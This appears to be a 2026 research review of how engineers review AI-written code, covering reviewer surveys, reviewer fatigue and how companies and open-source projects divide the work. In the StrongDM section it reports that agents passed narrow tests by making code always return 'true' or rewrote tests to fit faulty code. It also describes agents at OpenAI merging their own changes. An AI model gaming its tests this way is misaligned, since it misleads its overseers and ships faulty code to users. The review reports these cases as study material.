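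More people wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves, but the share who would simulate the code in their heads fell from 56% to 46%. Some may prefer to work through the cases by running the code. The share who would rewrite part of the logic to check it rose from 11% to 21%. The mix of methods changed, but respondents chose about three on average for either kind of PR.

They also ranked eight activities by how much time they spend on each. Understanding the intent from the description ranked first for human-written PRs but fourth for AI-written ones, behind reasoning about difficult logic, checking tests for risky behaviour and reading the surrounding code. Running the code moved up to fifth. Writing feedback and evaluating the design moved down, which could be a loss for the team, since reviewers use both to pass on knowledge and keep the code maintainable. The ranks are relative,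 so they don't show whether reviewing AI-written code takes longer overall.

### Trust in the person behind the agent

When a person wrote the code, about 78% of reviewers considered the author's track record in deciding whether to trust it, and 73% considered the author's familiarity with that part of the program. For AI-authored pull requests, the most common AI-specific cue was the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent, which 58% considered. Only 32% considered the reputation of the AI tool.

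But reviewers did not treat the prompter as a full substitute for an author. Only 44% considered the prompter's familiarity with the code. While 71% would ask an author to clarify difficult logic, only 50% would ask a prompter. For example, an engineer who delegated the payment change might not be able to explain why the agent left out the key.

When asked what makes AI-authored PRs harder to approve, 158 of 225 people described them as harder. Of those 158, 41% said the code didn't reflect knowledge of the project or its business, which was the most common reason. Nearly 30% mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and 16% mentioned weak or misleading tests and explanations. Because the question was worded as if approval were harder, the answers are better evidence of why people find it harder than of how many do.

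The survey's design may also have exaggerated the differences. Each question about human-written PRs came first, with the matching AI question on the same page, which invited respondents to contrast them. Respondents may also have pictured different kinds of change for the two questions, such as a trusted colleague's small fix and a stranger's enormous AI-written PR. This could help explain why the survey found large differences when most label experiments found little or no effect on reviewers' decisions. A label changes only what a reviewer believes about the source, whereas a real AI-authored PR may also be larger, have weaker tests and have nobody who can explain it.

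### Which PRs reviewers take up

Reviewers also have to decide whether to review a PR at all. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Rahman and colleagues, covers this decision. It almost certainly reports the same survey, so agreement between the two papers isn't independent confirmation. Both report 261 responses cut to 239, the same number of respondents from each leading country, and the same ethics approval number.

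Respondents rated how likely they were to accept various changes without further explanation once the automated checks had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79% | 62% |
| Restructuring that should not change behaviour | 52% | 20% |
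| Performance improvements | 23% | 12% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12% | 11% |
| Login or security code | 8% | 5% |
| Complex new features | 12% | 8% |

The gap is widest for restructuring. A person who restructures code by hand usually knows what it has to keep doing, and reviewers seem to give authors credit for that knowledge. Almost nobody would accept an unexplained change to security code from anyone. The question about AI-written code put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation, so some of the gaps may come from the wording.

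Most respondents would accept AI-generated tests without asking for an explanation. That may be too lenient, because other people will later rely on those tests. For example, if a reviewer approves a mock payment service that never loses a reply, the tests will still pass even if a later change to the payment code mishandles lost replies.

Before starting a detailed review of an AI-authored PR, 67% of respondents wanted the automated checks to pass and 57% wanted a clear description. A vague, AI-generated description was the most common reason to postpone or skip a review (65%). About half would put off a very large PR that nobody had split up, or one that changed behaviour without tests. Only 19% used the same criteria for starting a review regardless of who wrote the PR.

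Reviewers were more lenient towards newcomers than these conditions might suggest. When they suspected that a stranger had submitted AI output and might never return, 56% would ask for evidence that the person understood the change, and only 13% would close a PR that looked like unedited AI output. Reviewers gave the most weight to a professional response to feedback, which 82% considered highly influential, and proper evidence of testing (81%). They gave much less weight to an active GitHub profile (23%). Someone without a reputation can meet these standards, although reviewers may be less patient in practice than they say they are.

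### What reviewers consider fair

About 17% of the 128 people who gave usable answers about unequal effort said they judged code by its quality and correctness, or by whether someone took responsibility for it, not by how it was produced. Demanding more evidence for the same code because AI wrote it may seem unfair, and an author who has tested an agent's work thoroughly could reasonably object to extra checks.

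Most respondents judged fairness by effort. In the same group, 57% said they gave more time and better feedback when the author had visibly worked on the change, and 43% described frustration at having to do the author's checking. One objected to authors saving ten minutes by taking up an hour of the reviewer's time. Respondents were generally willing to treat an AI-authored PR like any other if the submitter had tested it, could explain it and answered questions about it.

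That is a sensible way to divide the work, but visible effort is an imperfect guide to quality. An expert might direct an agent to a correct fix in a few minutes, while a beginner could spend days on a faulty one. A rule based on evidence avoids this problem better than one based on effort. For the payment change, a reviewer could ask every author for a test in which the reply never arrives, however long the author spent on the code.

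Rahman and colleagues argue that stricter treatment can be fair if the project tells people what is missing and lets them try again. Respondents' suggestions included smaller PRs, a limit on how many AI-authored PRs one person can have open, and specialist approval for changes to permissions or passwords.

### Who answers for the code

Accountability was the clearest difference in what makes reviewers stop and ask for more information. Rahman and colleagues found that unclear ownership would stop 29% of respondents when AI wrote the code, compared with 15% when a person did. Technical reasons differed little. For example, missing or weak tests would stop 47% of respondents for AI-written code and 48% for human-written code.

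Respondents also chose the information that would help them most at the start of a review. For AI-authored PRs, 34% wanted a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change", compared with 16% for human-written ones. About as many wanted a named maintenance owner for AI-authored PRs (13%) as for human-written ones (14%). Reviewers seem to want someone to accept responsibility for the particular change, which naming an owner doesn't guarantee.

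A promise to maintain the code doesn't guarantee that the engineer understands it either. The engineer who submits the payment change could sincerely sign one without having considered what happens if a reply is lost. The reviewer would learn more by asking about that case. Rahman and colleagues similarly suggest that authors state which claims they have checked themselves and what is still uncertain.

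### Stakes, time and interest

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about when they check its work. They were students and working professionals who used AI for many purposes, not professional code reviewers. They said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time, when the task bored them or when they had confidence in the AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless".

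Some of this was deliberate and reasonable, such as saving effort on unimportant work. But people did not always notice that they had stopped checking. One participant realised only after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found similar adjustments in interviews with 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at one large technology company. One developer said of serious engineering work, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

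Some developers used shortcuts that Rahman's respondents would probably have rejected in somebody else's PR. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or reviewed the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They also skimmed the agent's summary and trusted it most readily when they knew least. One developer who had never used a particular library reported usually having to trust the model about it. Another felt safer when two agents agreed, although both could miss the same error.

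These developers were checking their own agents' work, while Rahman and colleagues asked about PRs in general. The same person can be strict with a stranger's PR but relaxed about her own agent's code. Repeated corrections may add to the temptation to relax, because each fix can change unrelated code, so the developer has to read everything again.

### Feeling careful and finding the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether people's confidence in their checking was justified. They gave each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks and an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code passed the tests provided but contained a hidden fault. The researchers had warned participants that those tests covered only basic functions.

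Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond running the required tests, such as trying an example or asking the agent to look again. But a check aimed at the task's requirements produced evidence of the fault in only 35 cases, and in five of those the participant overlooked the evidence.

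In one task, which resembles the payment example, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. To find the bug, a participant had to try a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it. This supports the survey respondents' emphasis on critical cases, because an extra check helps only if it covers the case that fails.

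Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the figures don't show that slower checking would have found more faults. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of that improvement, and reviewers at work seldom get feedback so quickly. The tasks were short and took place in a laboratory, and one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

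### Why caution and rising approvals can coexist

Reviewers say they are cautious about AI-written code, but repeat reviewers in open-source projects approved more of it as they gained experience in early 2025. These findings can both be true, because a reviewer can become less strict over seven months and still be stricter with agents than with people she knows.

Reviewers also varied widely around the average. Of the 400 people whom Yu and colleagues followed, 52 never approved an agent's PR during the period and five approved every one they reviewed.

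Caution could even raise the approval rate. Suppose reviewers look at 100 AI-authored PRs and approve 30. If they instead skip the 40 with vague descriptions, only two of which they would have approved, they approve 28 of the remaining 60, or 47%, without lowering their standards. Authors who learn what reviewers want would push the rate up further. The approval records can't show how much of the rise came from this filtering, because they don't include the PRs reviewers chose not to open.

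Reviewers may not always follow the standards they describe. A survey question about an unverified part of a change makes them think about the risk, which they may not do when working through a long queue of plausible PRs. The confidence ratings in the laboratory suggest that reviewers could become less careful without noticing, and then honestly report that they are careful. Time pressure makes this more likely, and may be one reason silent approvals rose at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output.

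Rahman and colleagues recruited some of their respondents from projects in AIDev, the same collection of PRs that Yu and colleagues used. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can compare them with the respondents' actual reviews. A future survey could ask for permission to make that comparison and have experts look for faults in the PRs that each respondent approved.

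## Surveys and interviews on whether reviewing is satisfying

The job characteristics model suggests that someone who only reviews code will find the work much less motivating than writing it. Survey results from 2026 are more mixed. Most engineers who use agents enjoy coding more than before, but most reviewers in the largest survey find review more draining. These results can both be true because the first covers the whole job of working with agents and the second covers only reviewing. None of these surveys asked the same people how much they enjoy reviewing code and how much they enjoy writing it, so the two can only be compared indirectly.

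### The largest survey of reviewers

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational company. They do not name the company, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and the company's ethics reviewers approved the study.

Newman and colleagues chose most of the interviewees because they had commented on the most PRs in two large repositories, so the interviews come from people under unusual strain. For the survey, which reached a wider group, they drew a random sample of 50,000 people who had recently commented on the company's code platform, and emailed 28,130 of them in July and August 2026. About 9% gave usable answers, or 6% counting only finished surveys. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing.

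With so few replies, the results could be biased in either direction. Overwhelmed reviewers may have been glad of a chance to complain, or too busy to answer. The questions about how review had changed also relied on people's memory. Each person saw only some of those questions, so most of the comparisons rest on about 240 to 320 answers and have a margin of error of five or six percentage points.

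### More interesting reviews and more tired reviewers

The table shows how 322 people compared reviewing now with reviewing before their colleagues used AI to write code. The remaining respondents neither agreed nor disagreed.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted towards design, intent and other high-level concerns | 71% | 14% |
| I spend more effort checking that PRs address the right problem | 56% | 15% |
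| Authors discuss design with me less in advance | 44% | 20% |
| Authors take my comments less personally | 31% | 12% |
| Review is less valuable for learning new ways to code | 50% | 28% |
| Reviewing feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| Review drains me more | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |
| Review is less valuable for keeping up my understanding of the codebase | 43% | 38% |

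The move towards design was an improvement for some interviewees, who trusted an AI reviewer to deal with small faults and could spend their time on larger questions. Others had moved to larger questions because they could no longer read everything line by line. Both groups would agree with the first statement in the table.

Agents also let authors try out a design by building it, which may be why they discuss it less beforehand. The reviewer can then be the first colleague to question the design, and by then the code already exists. That gives her more influence than checking variable names, but telling someone to start again is harder than advising them before they begin.

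Of those asked, 78% said AI tools had improved the quality of their reviews, 4% said the tools had lowered it, and 68% said the tools had made them faster at reviewing. The most common use was to understand a PR. But 46% said that, at least half the time, they worried after relying on AI that they had not looked closely enough themselves.

A different group of respondents answered the fatigue questions, so the survey can't show whether people who found AI helpful were less tired. In that group, 47% said that reviewing less thoroughly than they would like now happens more often, and 19% said it happens less often. An AI tool could help a reviewer find more in ten minutes while her growing queue leaves her only ten minutes for a PR that needs thirty. People's opinions of their own checking are also unreliable, as the laboratory study of hidden faults showed.

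### What wears reviewers down

The most common complaint was about the size of PRs. Of those who compared the two periods, 60% said they now more often receive PRs that are too large or touch too many files, and 13% said less often. Also, 42% reported more frequent pressure to review faster. One interviewee said of PR authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Overall, 62% had found it difficult to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews in the previous six weeks, and 18% had not.

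Reviewers also struggle with authors who don't understand their own PRs. About half (49%) said authors now more often can't explain or justify a change when asked, while 26% said this had become less common. The reviewer then has to work out the reason for the change, which takes longer and is more tiring than asking a colleague.

Some authors pass review comments straight to an agent and send back whatever it produces. One reviewer described being "just a pass through back to these LLMs" instead of mentoring engineers. Another spent a long time trying to coach an author's AI through a change, but it couldn't make the change properly. This helps explain the loss of mentoring, because reviewers who may write careful comments to help junior colleagues learn have less reason to do so if the colleagues only paste them into a chat window.

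The survey did not confirm every complaint from the interviews. More respondents said that repeated mistakes, disrespect for their time and replies that missed the point had become less common than said they had become more common. 47% said that PR descriptions now lack necessary context less often, and 20% said more often. Newman and colleagues suggest that their interviewees' heavy review loads may explain part of the difference. Because agents readily write descriptions, a PR can come with a better explanation even when its author is less able to answer questions about it.

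In the survey, people who had used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who had not (r = 0.16). The most likely reason is that overloaded people turn to AI for help. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that he could otherwise spend eight hours a day just on reviews. The survey result shows that the tools have not solved the problem, but they may still help, since he might have been even further behind without his agent.

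### How a heavy load could become a lasting problem

Agarwal and colleagues, who also counted reviews in public repositories, built a theory of how these pressures affect one another. They gathered 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance and took a sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Language models labelled the claims in each text. The researchers then turned thousands of labels by hand into a diagram of 26 factors and 67 links between them.

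In this theory, reviewers lose motivation for three reasons. A heavy load tires them. Reviewing takes up more of their week, leaving less time for coding, which many of them prefer. And trying to work out why code was written as it was is dispiriting when the reasons can't be recovered. Less motivated reviewers read less closely, so they learn less about the codebase, which makes the next review harder. Their colleagues learn less too, and fewer people feel responsible for the code.

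If the theory is right, a company can't solve the problem by moving engineers into full-time reviewing. The queue would shrink, but reviewers who seldom write code would lose motivation and eventually some of the skill they need to review well. A company could test this by giving some overloaded reviewers fewer PRs to review and others more time to write code, then comparing how closely each group reads PRs after a few months.

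The evidence for the theory is what people chose to write in public. Early adopters with strong opinions write more than engineers who quietly do their jobs. Companies that sell review tools have a reason to describe human reviewers as exhausted and overwhelmed, and some of the texts may themselves be AI-written. Agarwal and colleagues ran paired searches for opposing views, and told some of the models to look for harm and others for benefit. This helps include both sides, but it can't show how many engineers hold each view. They describe the theory as proposed, not validated.

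The company survey is consistent with part of it, since reviewers reported both heavier workloads and more fatigue. But neither study shows that the workload caused the fatigue or that tired reviewers missed more faults.

### Enjoying the work more but finding it less satisfying

The results were more positive in a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, which Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) conducted in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Agents had made coding more enjoyable for 72% of respondents and reduced the workload for 83%. But 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, the highest share for any of the ten supervision tasks in the survey.

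About a quarter of respondents (49 of 198) agreed both that agents made coding more enjoyable and that they had reduced their satisfaction with the work. They were roughly a third of those who enjoyed coding more. One person wrote that the move from writing to mostly reviewing "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

An engineer can enjoy watching a feature appear in ten minutes and still feel at the end of the week that she made very little, so these answers need not conflict. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (Starr, Mann and Storey, 2026) draws on interviews with professional developers to distinguish flow, which is absorption in a task, from momentum, which is the experience of moving towards a goal. An agent could add to an engineer's momentum while interrupting her flow.

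Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, found that people felt less absorbed when programming with AI. They asked 48 people, mostly software engineers, to rate 26 statements about programming with and without AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Average agreement that they entered a state of deep focus was 4.25 without AI and 3.02 with it. Ratings for control over design and architecture fell from 4.54 to 3.38 with AI, and ratings for switching between tasks rose from 3.40 to 3.96. How far people felt they were solving problems that mattered to users or to a project did not clearly change.

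The losses were concentrated among experienced programmers. Across all the statements, people with at least five years' experience gave ratings that were 0.64 points less favourable with AI, compared with 0.10 points among the rest. Most of the newer programmers had spent two years or less coding without AI, so they had little experience of the old work to miss. If this pattern holds in larger samples, complaints about the new work may become less common as more people join who have never done the old work, even if the job has not improved.

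Nine other people who had never programmed with AI expected a drop of 1.27 points, while users reported a drop of 0.48. Some engineers may therefore be dreading a change that would bother them less than they think. But people who expect to dislike AI may have good reasons to avoid it, in which case the users' ratings would be a poor guide to how they would feel.

How engineers feel also depends on which tasks the agent takes over. According to Mali and colleagues, a survey of 481 programmers by Sergeyuk and colleagues found that people most enjoyed building new features and were least willing to delegate that work. They were most willing to delegate tests and written documents, which they enjoyed least. Developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) also liked using AI for unit tests, routine code and other tedious work. Agents can now build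 features too, so engineers who delegate everything give up the work they enjoy most.

On the other hand, agents may spare people some of the unhappiness of being stuck on a problem. Mali and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 developers in which being stuck was among the most frequent causes of unhappiness.

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Mali and colleagues used a random sample, and both concentrated on people who use AI. Engineers who tried agents and gave them up, or left the profession, are missing. Wu and colleagues also discarded about two thirds of submissions, mostly because people answered suspiciously fast. These surveys are good evidence that many engineers have mixed feelings, but weaker evidence of how many.

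### Who gains from the change and who loses

The most detailed account of unhappy engineers is *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026), based on interviews with 21 employees of a Danish company about a year after it introduced AI tools. All ten software engineers among them described some loss of meaning or satisfaction and some disruption to their identity as people who write code. One now felt like "a software engineer who prompts an AI and then reads the code". Another had taken pride in moving quickly around a codebase with keyboard shortcuts, a skill that no longer mattered much.

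People in other jobs described the change differently. None of the three testers reported a loss of craft, perhaps because their job had always been to check software. One said of AI, "I really like working with it". An architect, whose job is to design systems rather than write most of their code, was delighted to be able to build prototypes without waiting for a developer. But the architect also felt like "just a prompt monkey" and complained that AI was taking away the fun parts of the work.

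These differences suggest that people judge the new work by what it replaces. An engineer who loved writing code loses the part of the job that made it worthwhile. An architect gains the ability to build things, and an engineer who mainly likes seeing a customer's problem solved might gain too. Three testers and three architects are far too few to establish this, but it would explain why colleagues with the same tools can disagree about whether the job has improved.

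The finding that all ten engineers felt a loss is also less dramatic than it sounds. Alami and colleagues counted anyone who mentioned a loss at least once, so the figure doesn't measure how badly it affected them. The study's aim was to find psychological costs, and the interviewers asked about concerns. The participants were volunteers, and 19 of the 21 had worked in the industry for at least ten years, which made them the people most likely to remember and miss writing code by hand.

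### Whose code it is

Reviewing may satisfy people less than writing partly because the result doesn't feel like theirs. Mali and colleagues describe a psychological theory that people come to feel they own something by controlling it, knowing it intimately and putting effort into it. An engineer who delegates a feature does less of all three.

In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) had each developer work with an AI assistant that gave minimal help, one that made substantial suggestions and one that wrote all the code. The more the AI contributed, the less the developers felt that the code was theirs. Their sense that the code reflected who they were held up until the AI wrote everything, then dropped sharply. They also felt less responsible when the AI did more, but they remained just as willing to accept accountability for the code once it was in use.

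This willingness reassures customers but is uncomfortable for engineers, who may have to answer for code that no longer feels like theirs. An engineer who only approved a payment system, rather than writing it by hand, may take little pride in it when it works but still worry just as much that it will fail.

Weaker ownership has some advantages. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, more people agreed than disagreed that authors now take criticism less personally, and some interviewees felt freer to point out small faults or worried less about tone. The same detachment could make authors more likely to forward comments to an agent without reading them.

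A team needs somebody who knows the code well enough to maintain it. According to one source in the collection by Agarwal and colleagues, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". Reviewers at the large company were divided on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase. One was reluctant to let his review agent run on its own, even though he would have had less to review, because reviewing was his "main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

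### Whether the work is degrading

A test manager at the Danish company feared a future of "reviewing stuff, which nobody likes". People can dislike a task that isn't degrading, so a fairer test is whether reviewers have control over their work, can use their skills, get credit for what they do and are blamed only for what they could have prevented.

Reviewing AI-written code takes skill, and by that measure it is not degrading. Reviewers have to weigh a design, recognise an unnecessary feature and notice code that is wrong in ways its tests don't reveal. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes three demands on people who supervise agents: keeping the work in line with what they intended, holding it to their standards and understanding code they did not write. All three require expertise. Many engineers miss using a different skill, which is a real loss but does not make reviewing menial.

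Control depends on whose code the engineer is reviewing. People who direct their own agents can decide when not to use them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves was faster or easier, and 51% did so to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. A peer reviewer has much less choice, because the number of PRs she receives depends on her colleagues and their agents. Managers can also reduce people's control over how they use AI. The Danish company did not require anyone to use it, but asked staff to assess themselves on a five-level scale of AI use and encouraged them to move up. The test manager called this measurement "very offensive and uncomfortable".

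Engineers get little recognition for reviewing. Interviewees at the large company said performance reviews could give more weight to the number of PRs an engineer merged. One said leaders expected code in 40 minutes because AI could produce it that fast, but allowed no time for reviewing it. Only 27% of the respondents asked had seen their organisation encourage or reward code review. An engineer who spends an afternoon stopping a colleague's bad change may therefore seem to have achieved less than the colleague who submitted it.

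Blame is the strongest reason to call the work degrading. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. An engineer at the Danish company said of AI, "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong". None of the studies recorded whether companies punished reviewers for faults they had missed. Still, holding people responsible for work they have no time to understand is unfair even if nothing goes wrong.

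The word "degrading" therefore fits some reviewing jobs but not reviewing in general. It reasonably describes a job in which an engineer receives more PRs than she can read, from authors who can't explain them, and is blamed for missing faults but gets no credit for finding them. It fits poorly when she directs an agent, has enough time to check its work and sees the result reach customers. These conditions depend mostly on decisions by managers and PR authors, so a company can change them without waiting for better AI.

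### What reviewers say would help

Newman and colleagues asked people which measures they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The table lists the eight most popular of the 14 measures that were not mainly about AI review tools.

| Measure | Used or seen | In top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own PRs before submitting them | 41% | 27% |
| Give reviewers more context on the author's intent or decisions | 36% | 26% |
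| Document unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Require PRs to be ready before requesting review | 41% | 15% |
| Improve how PRs reach the right reviewer | 26% | 12% |
| Block PRs above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Invest more in review tools or processes | 19% | 11% |

Assigning more people or hours to review tied with the last two at 11%. Meetings and messages about review culture came last, with 3%.

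Both leading measures require more work from the author. If the engineer who delegated the payment change in the previous section had to check it and state that each guest must pay only once, she might notice the missing idempotency key. Even if she didn't, the reviewer would know what to test. Documentation helps people and agents, since an agent can't follow an unwritten rule that only a senior engineer knows.

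Limits on PR size ranked low, even though oversized PRs were the most common complaint. Only 18% of respondents had used or seen such limits, so many may not have known whether they help. Respondents also saw limited value in knowing how a PR was made, including whether AI wrote it and how well the author understood it. Only 10% put this information in their top two. This fits the experiments in which labelling code as AI-written made little difference to how people reviewed it.

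In a separate ranking of ways to use AI for review, respondents again most preferred having authors run it on their own PRs before asking a person to look. About 69% of respondents had done this or seen it done.

These rankings are opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not test whether any of the measures reduced fatigue or helped catch more faults. Author-side review also moves work from the reviewer to the author, who may be just as tired. It should still save time overall when the author knows the task best, or when one careful reading spares several reviewers from finding the same mistake.

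The saving depends on authors doing the check properly. One engineering manager asked everyone on the team to run an AI review before opening a PR, then ran the same review on the submitted code to see whether they had. This second review can reveal an author who skipped the tool, but not one who accepted all its suggestions and still couldn't explain the change.

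## How companies and projects have divided the work

Above all, reviewers in the largest survey wanted authors to check their own PRs before asking anyone else to look. Some organisations have made that a rule, while others no longer require anyone to read the code. The table compares four arrangements: those of a team at the security company StrongDM, a team at OpenAI, and two open-source projects, the Debian operating system and the web development tool webpack.

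| | Specifies | Writes | Checks | Approves | Answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongDM team | People | Agents | Agents, using test scenarios | No human reviewer | Not specified |
| OpenAI team | People | Agents | Mostly agents | Often the agent itself | Not specified |
| Debian | Contributor | Contributor or AI | Contributor, then the usual process | The usual process | Contributor |
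| webpack | Contributor | Contributor or AI | Contributor, then project members | Project members | Contributor |

### StrongDM's ban on human review

StrongDM sells software that controls employees' access to company systems. In July 2025, its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, and two colleagues started a team whose rules include a ban on people writing or reviewing code, as McCarthy (2026) describes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. StrongDM says people still define what the software should do, which situations it must handle and what constraints matter. Agents then write the code and revise it until it works.

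The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough, because an agent could pass a narrow test by making the program always return "true", or rewrite the test to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. The software developer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), he compares hidden scenarios to tests by an outside quality team.

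For the hotel site, one scenario could check that a guest who books the night the clocks go back and then cancels gets back exactly what they paid. This would expose the refund error even though the agent never changed the refund file, but only if someone thought to include a cancellation.

The team uses the scenarios to calculate a score called satisfaction, the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user. A language model can judge the runs. If 990 out of 1,000 look satisfactory, the score is 99%. The score doesn't show how serious the problems in the other ten are, such as whether a page loaded slowly or someone had access to files they shouldn't see.

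The team had agents build working copies of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. Willison understood that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. The team also wanted the copies to work with the code libraries that programmers use to connect to the real services, which gave the agents an outside standard to meet. A copy could still lack behaviour that isn't evident from the documentation or libraries, just as the mock payment service in the earlier example never lost a reply.

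StrongDM has released some of the team's software, including a storage program of about 32,000 lines, but McCarthy gives no figures for faults, outages or security holes. The account shows that a small team can build working software this way, but not how safe the software is. This way of working may also be expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, which Willison converts to $20,000 a month, about 23 times what the company with the doubling order spent per developer on Claude Code in April 2026.

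It is also unclear who would answer for a serious failure. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that existing regulation is not prepared for software nobody has reviewed. When a reviewed change fails, an investigator can ask the reviewer why she approved it, but at StrongDM the investigator would have to ask whoever chose the scenarios.

The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Delinea and Yubico, a maker of physical security keys, now offer a product that requires a person to authorise the release of agent-written software. Yubico advertises a record that links every critical action to a verified human approver. Such a record would prove that a particular person authorised a release,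 but not that they understood it. The announcement doesn't mean that StrongDM's own team has changed its rules.

### OpenAI's product with optional human review

An OpenAI team went almost as far. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team built an internal product, starting in late August 2025, without writing any code by hand. People could review PRs but did not have to, and agents gradually took over almost all of the reviewing. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, checked its own changes, asked other agents for reviews, and revised the code until they had no more objections. Agents often merged their own PRs.

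In five months the team merged about 1,500 PRs, and the codebase grew to about a million lines. To read all of it, the three original engineers would each have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day, including weekends.

Instead, the engineers spent much of their time on rules that a program could enforce. They divided each part of the product into layers and allowed code in one layer to depend only on certain other layers. Linters, which are programs that check code against fixed rules, rejected any change that broke this structure. Their error messages included instructions for the agent on how to fix the violation.

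The team also preferred shared code to separate copies of the same function. At the hotel site, a single shared function for counting nights would have prevented the refund error, because there would have been no second copy of the faulty division. A rule like this can reduce how much a reviewer has to remember. Similarly, the engineers took decisions that existed only in chat threads or their own memories and wrote them down in files that Codex could read.

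Even so, the code got messier because Codex copied bad patterns along with good ones. For a time, the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The engineers then wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents regularly search for violations and propose corrections. People can review most of these corrections in under a minute.

Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product. But Lopopolo doesn't report the number of faults or compare the team with one that reviewed its code. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Codex. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the design of such a codebase will stay coherent over several years.

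The team requires few checks before PRs merge because it thinks mistakes are easy to correct and waiting wastes a lot of time. That is reasonable for a trial product used mostly by colleagues, but it would be a poor rule for the hotel's payment code, where a bug could charge guests twice before anyone fixes it.

### Rules that keep a person responsible

In August 2026, Debian's volunteers voted on nine options for handling generative AI and chose one called "Responsible Use of Generative AI", according to Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable*. Under the text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors should understand, review and test any AI-assisted work before they submit it, and they remain accountable for its quality whatever tools they used.

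Besides worrying about the code, supporters of a ban had argued that AI-written submissions from newcomers would exhaust reviewers, and that newcomers who depended on AI would not learn enough to replace reviewers who burned out. The winning rule should reduce the strain on reviewers if contributors follow it. It does less to ensure that newcomers learn enough to replace them, since someone can understand one small change without learning how the rest of the system works.

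Debian also encourages contributors to disclose their use of AI but does not require it. The experiments with provenance labels suggest that disclosure may have little effect on reviewers' decisions. Enforcement is a larger weakness. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* notes that Debian added no new check and relied on the review it already expected. Contributors usually leave no record of reviewing their own submissions, so Debian has to trust them to do it.

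Other projects have similar rules:

- webpack's *AI Usage Policy* requires contributors to read and review all AI-generated code before they ask anyone else to look. They should be able to answer questions about it, and newcomers should start with changes small enough to understand fully.
- LLVM, which makes tools that turn source code into runnable programs, bans submissions by agents without human approval. It also bans AI-assisted code that the contributor has not reviewed and understood, as Anderson (2026) reports in *LLVM project adopts "human in the loop" policy following AI-driven nuisance contributions*.
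- The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, requires contributors to understand their code and to write comments and documentation themselves, according to EFF. Having to explain code in their own words may make it harder for people to submit something they haven't understood.

Some projects are stricter. The file-server project copyparty tells contributors not to use AI to write code. FastAPI, a Python web framework, may close low-effort AI submissions and block the accounts that sent them. None of these policies comes with data on whether faulty submissions or reviewers' workloads decreased.

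The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, is a catalogue of testable requirements. Its appendix on AI-assisted coding (Appendix C in the Japanese edition) requires that agents be unable to approve, merge, sign or deploy their own output. This is easier to verify than whether contributors understand the code they submit, because an auditor can test whether an agent's account has permission to merge code.

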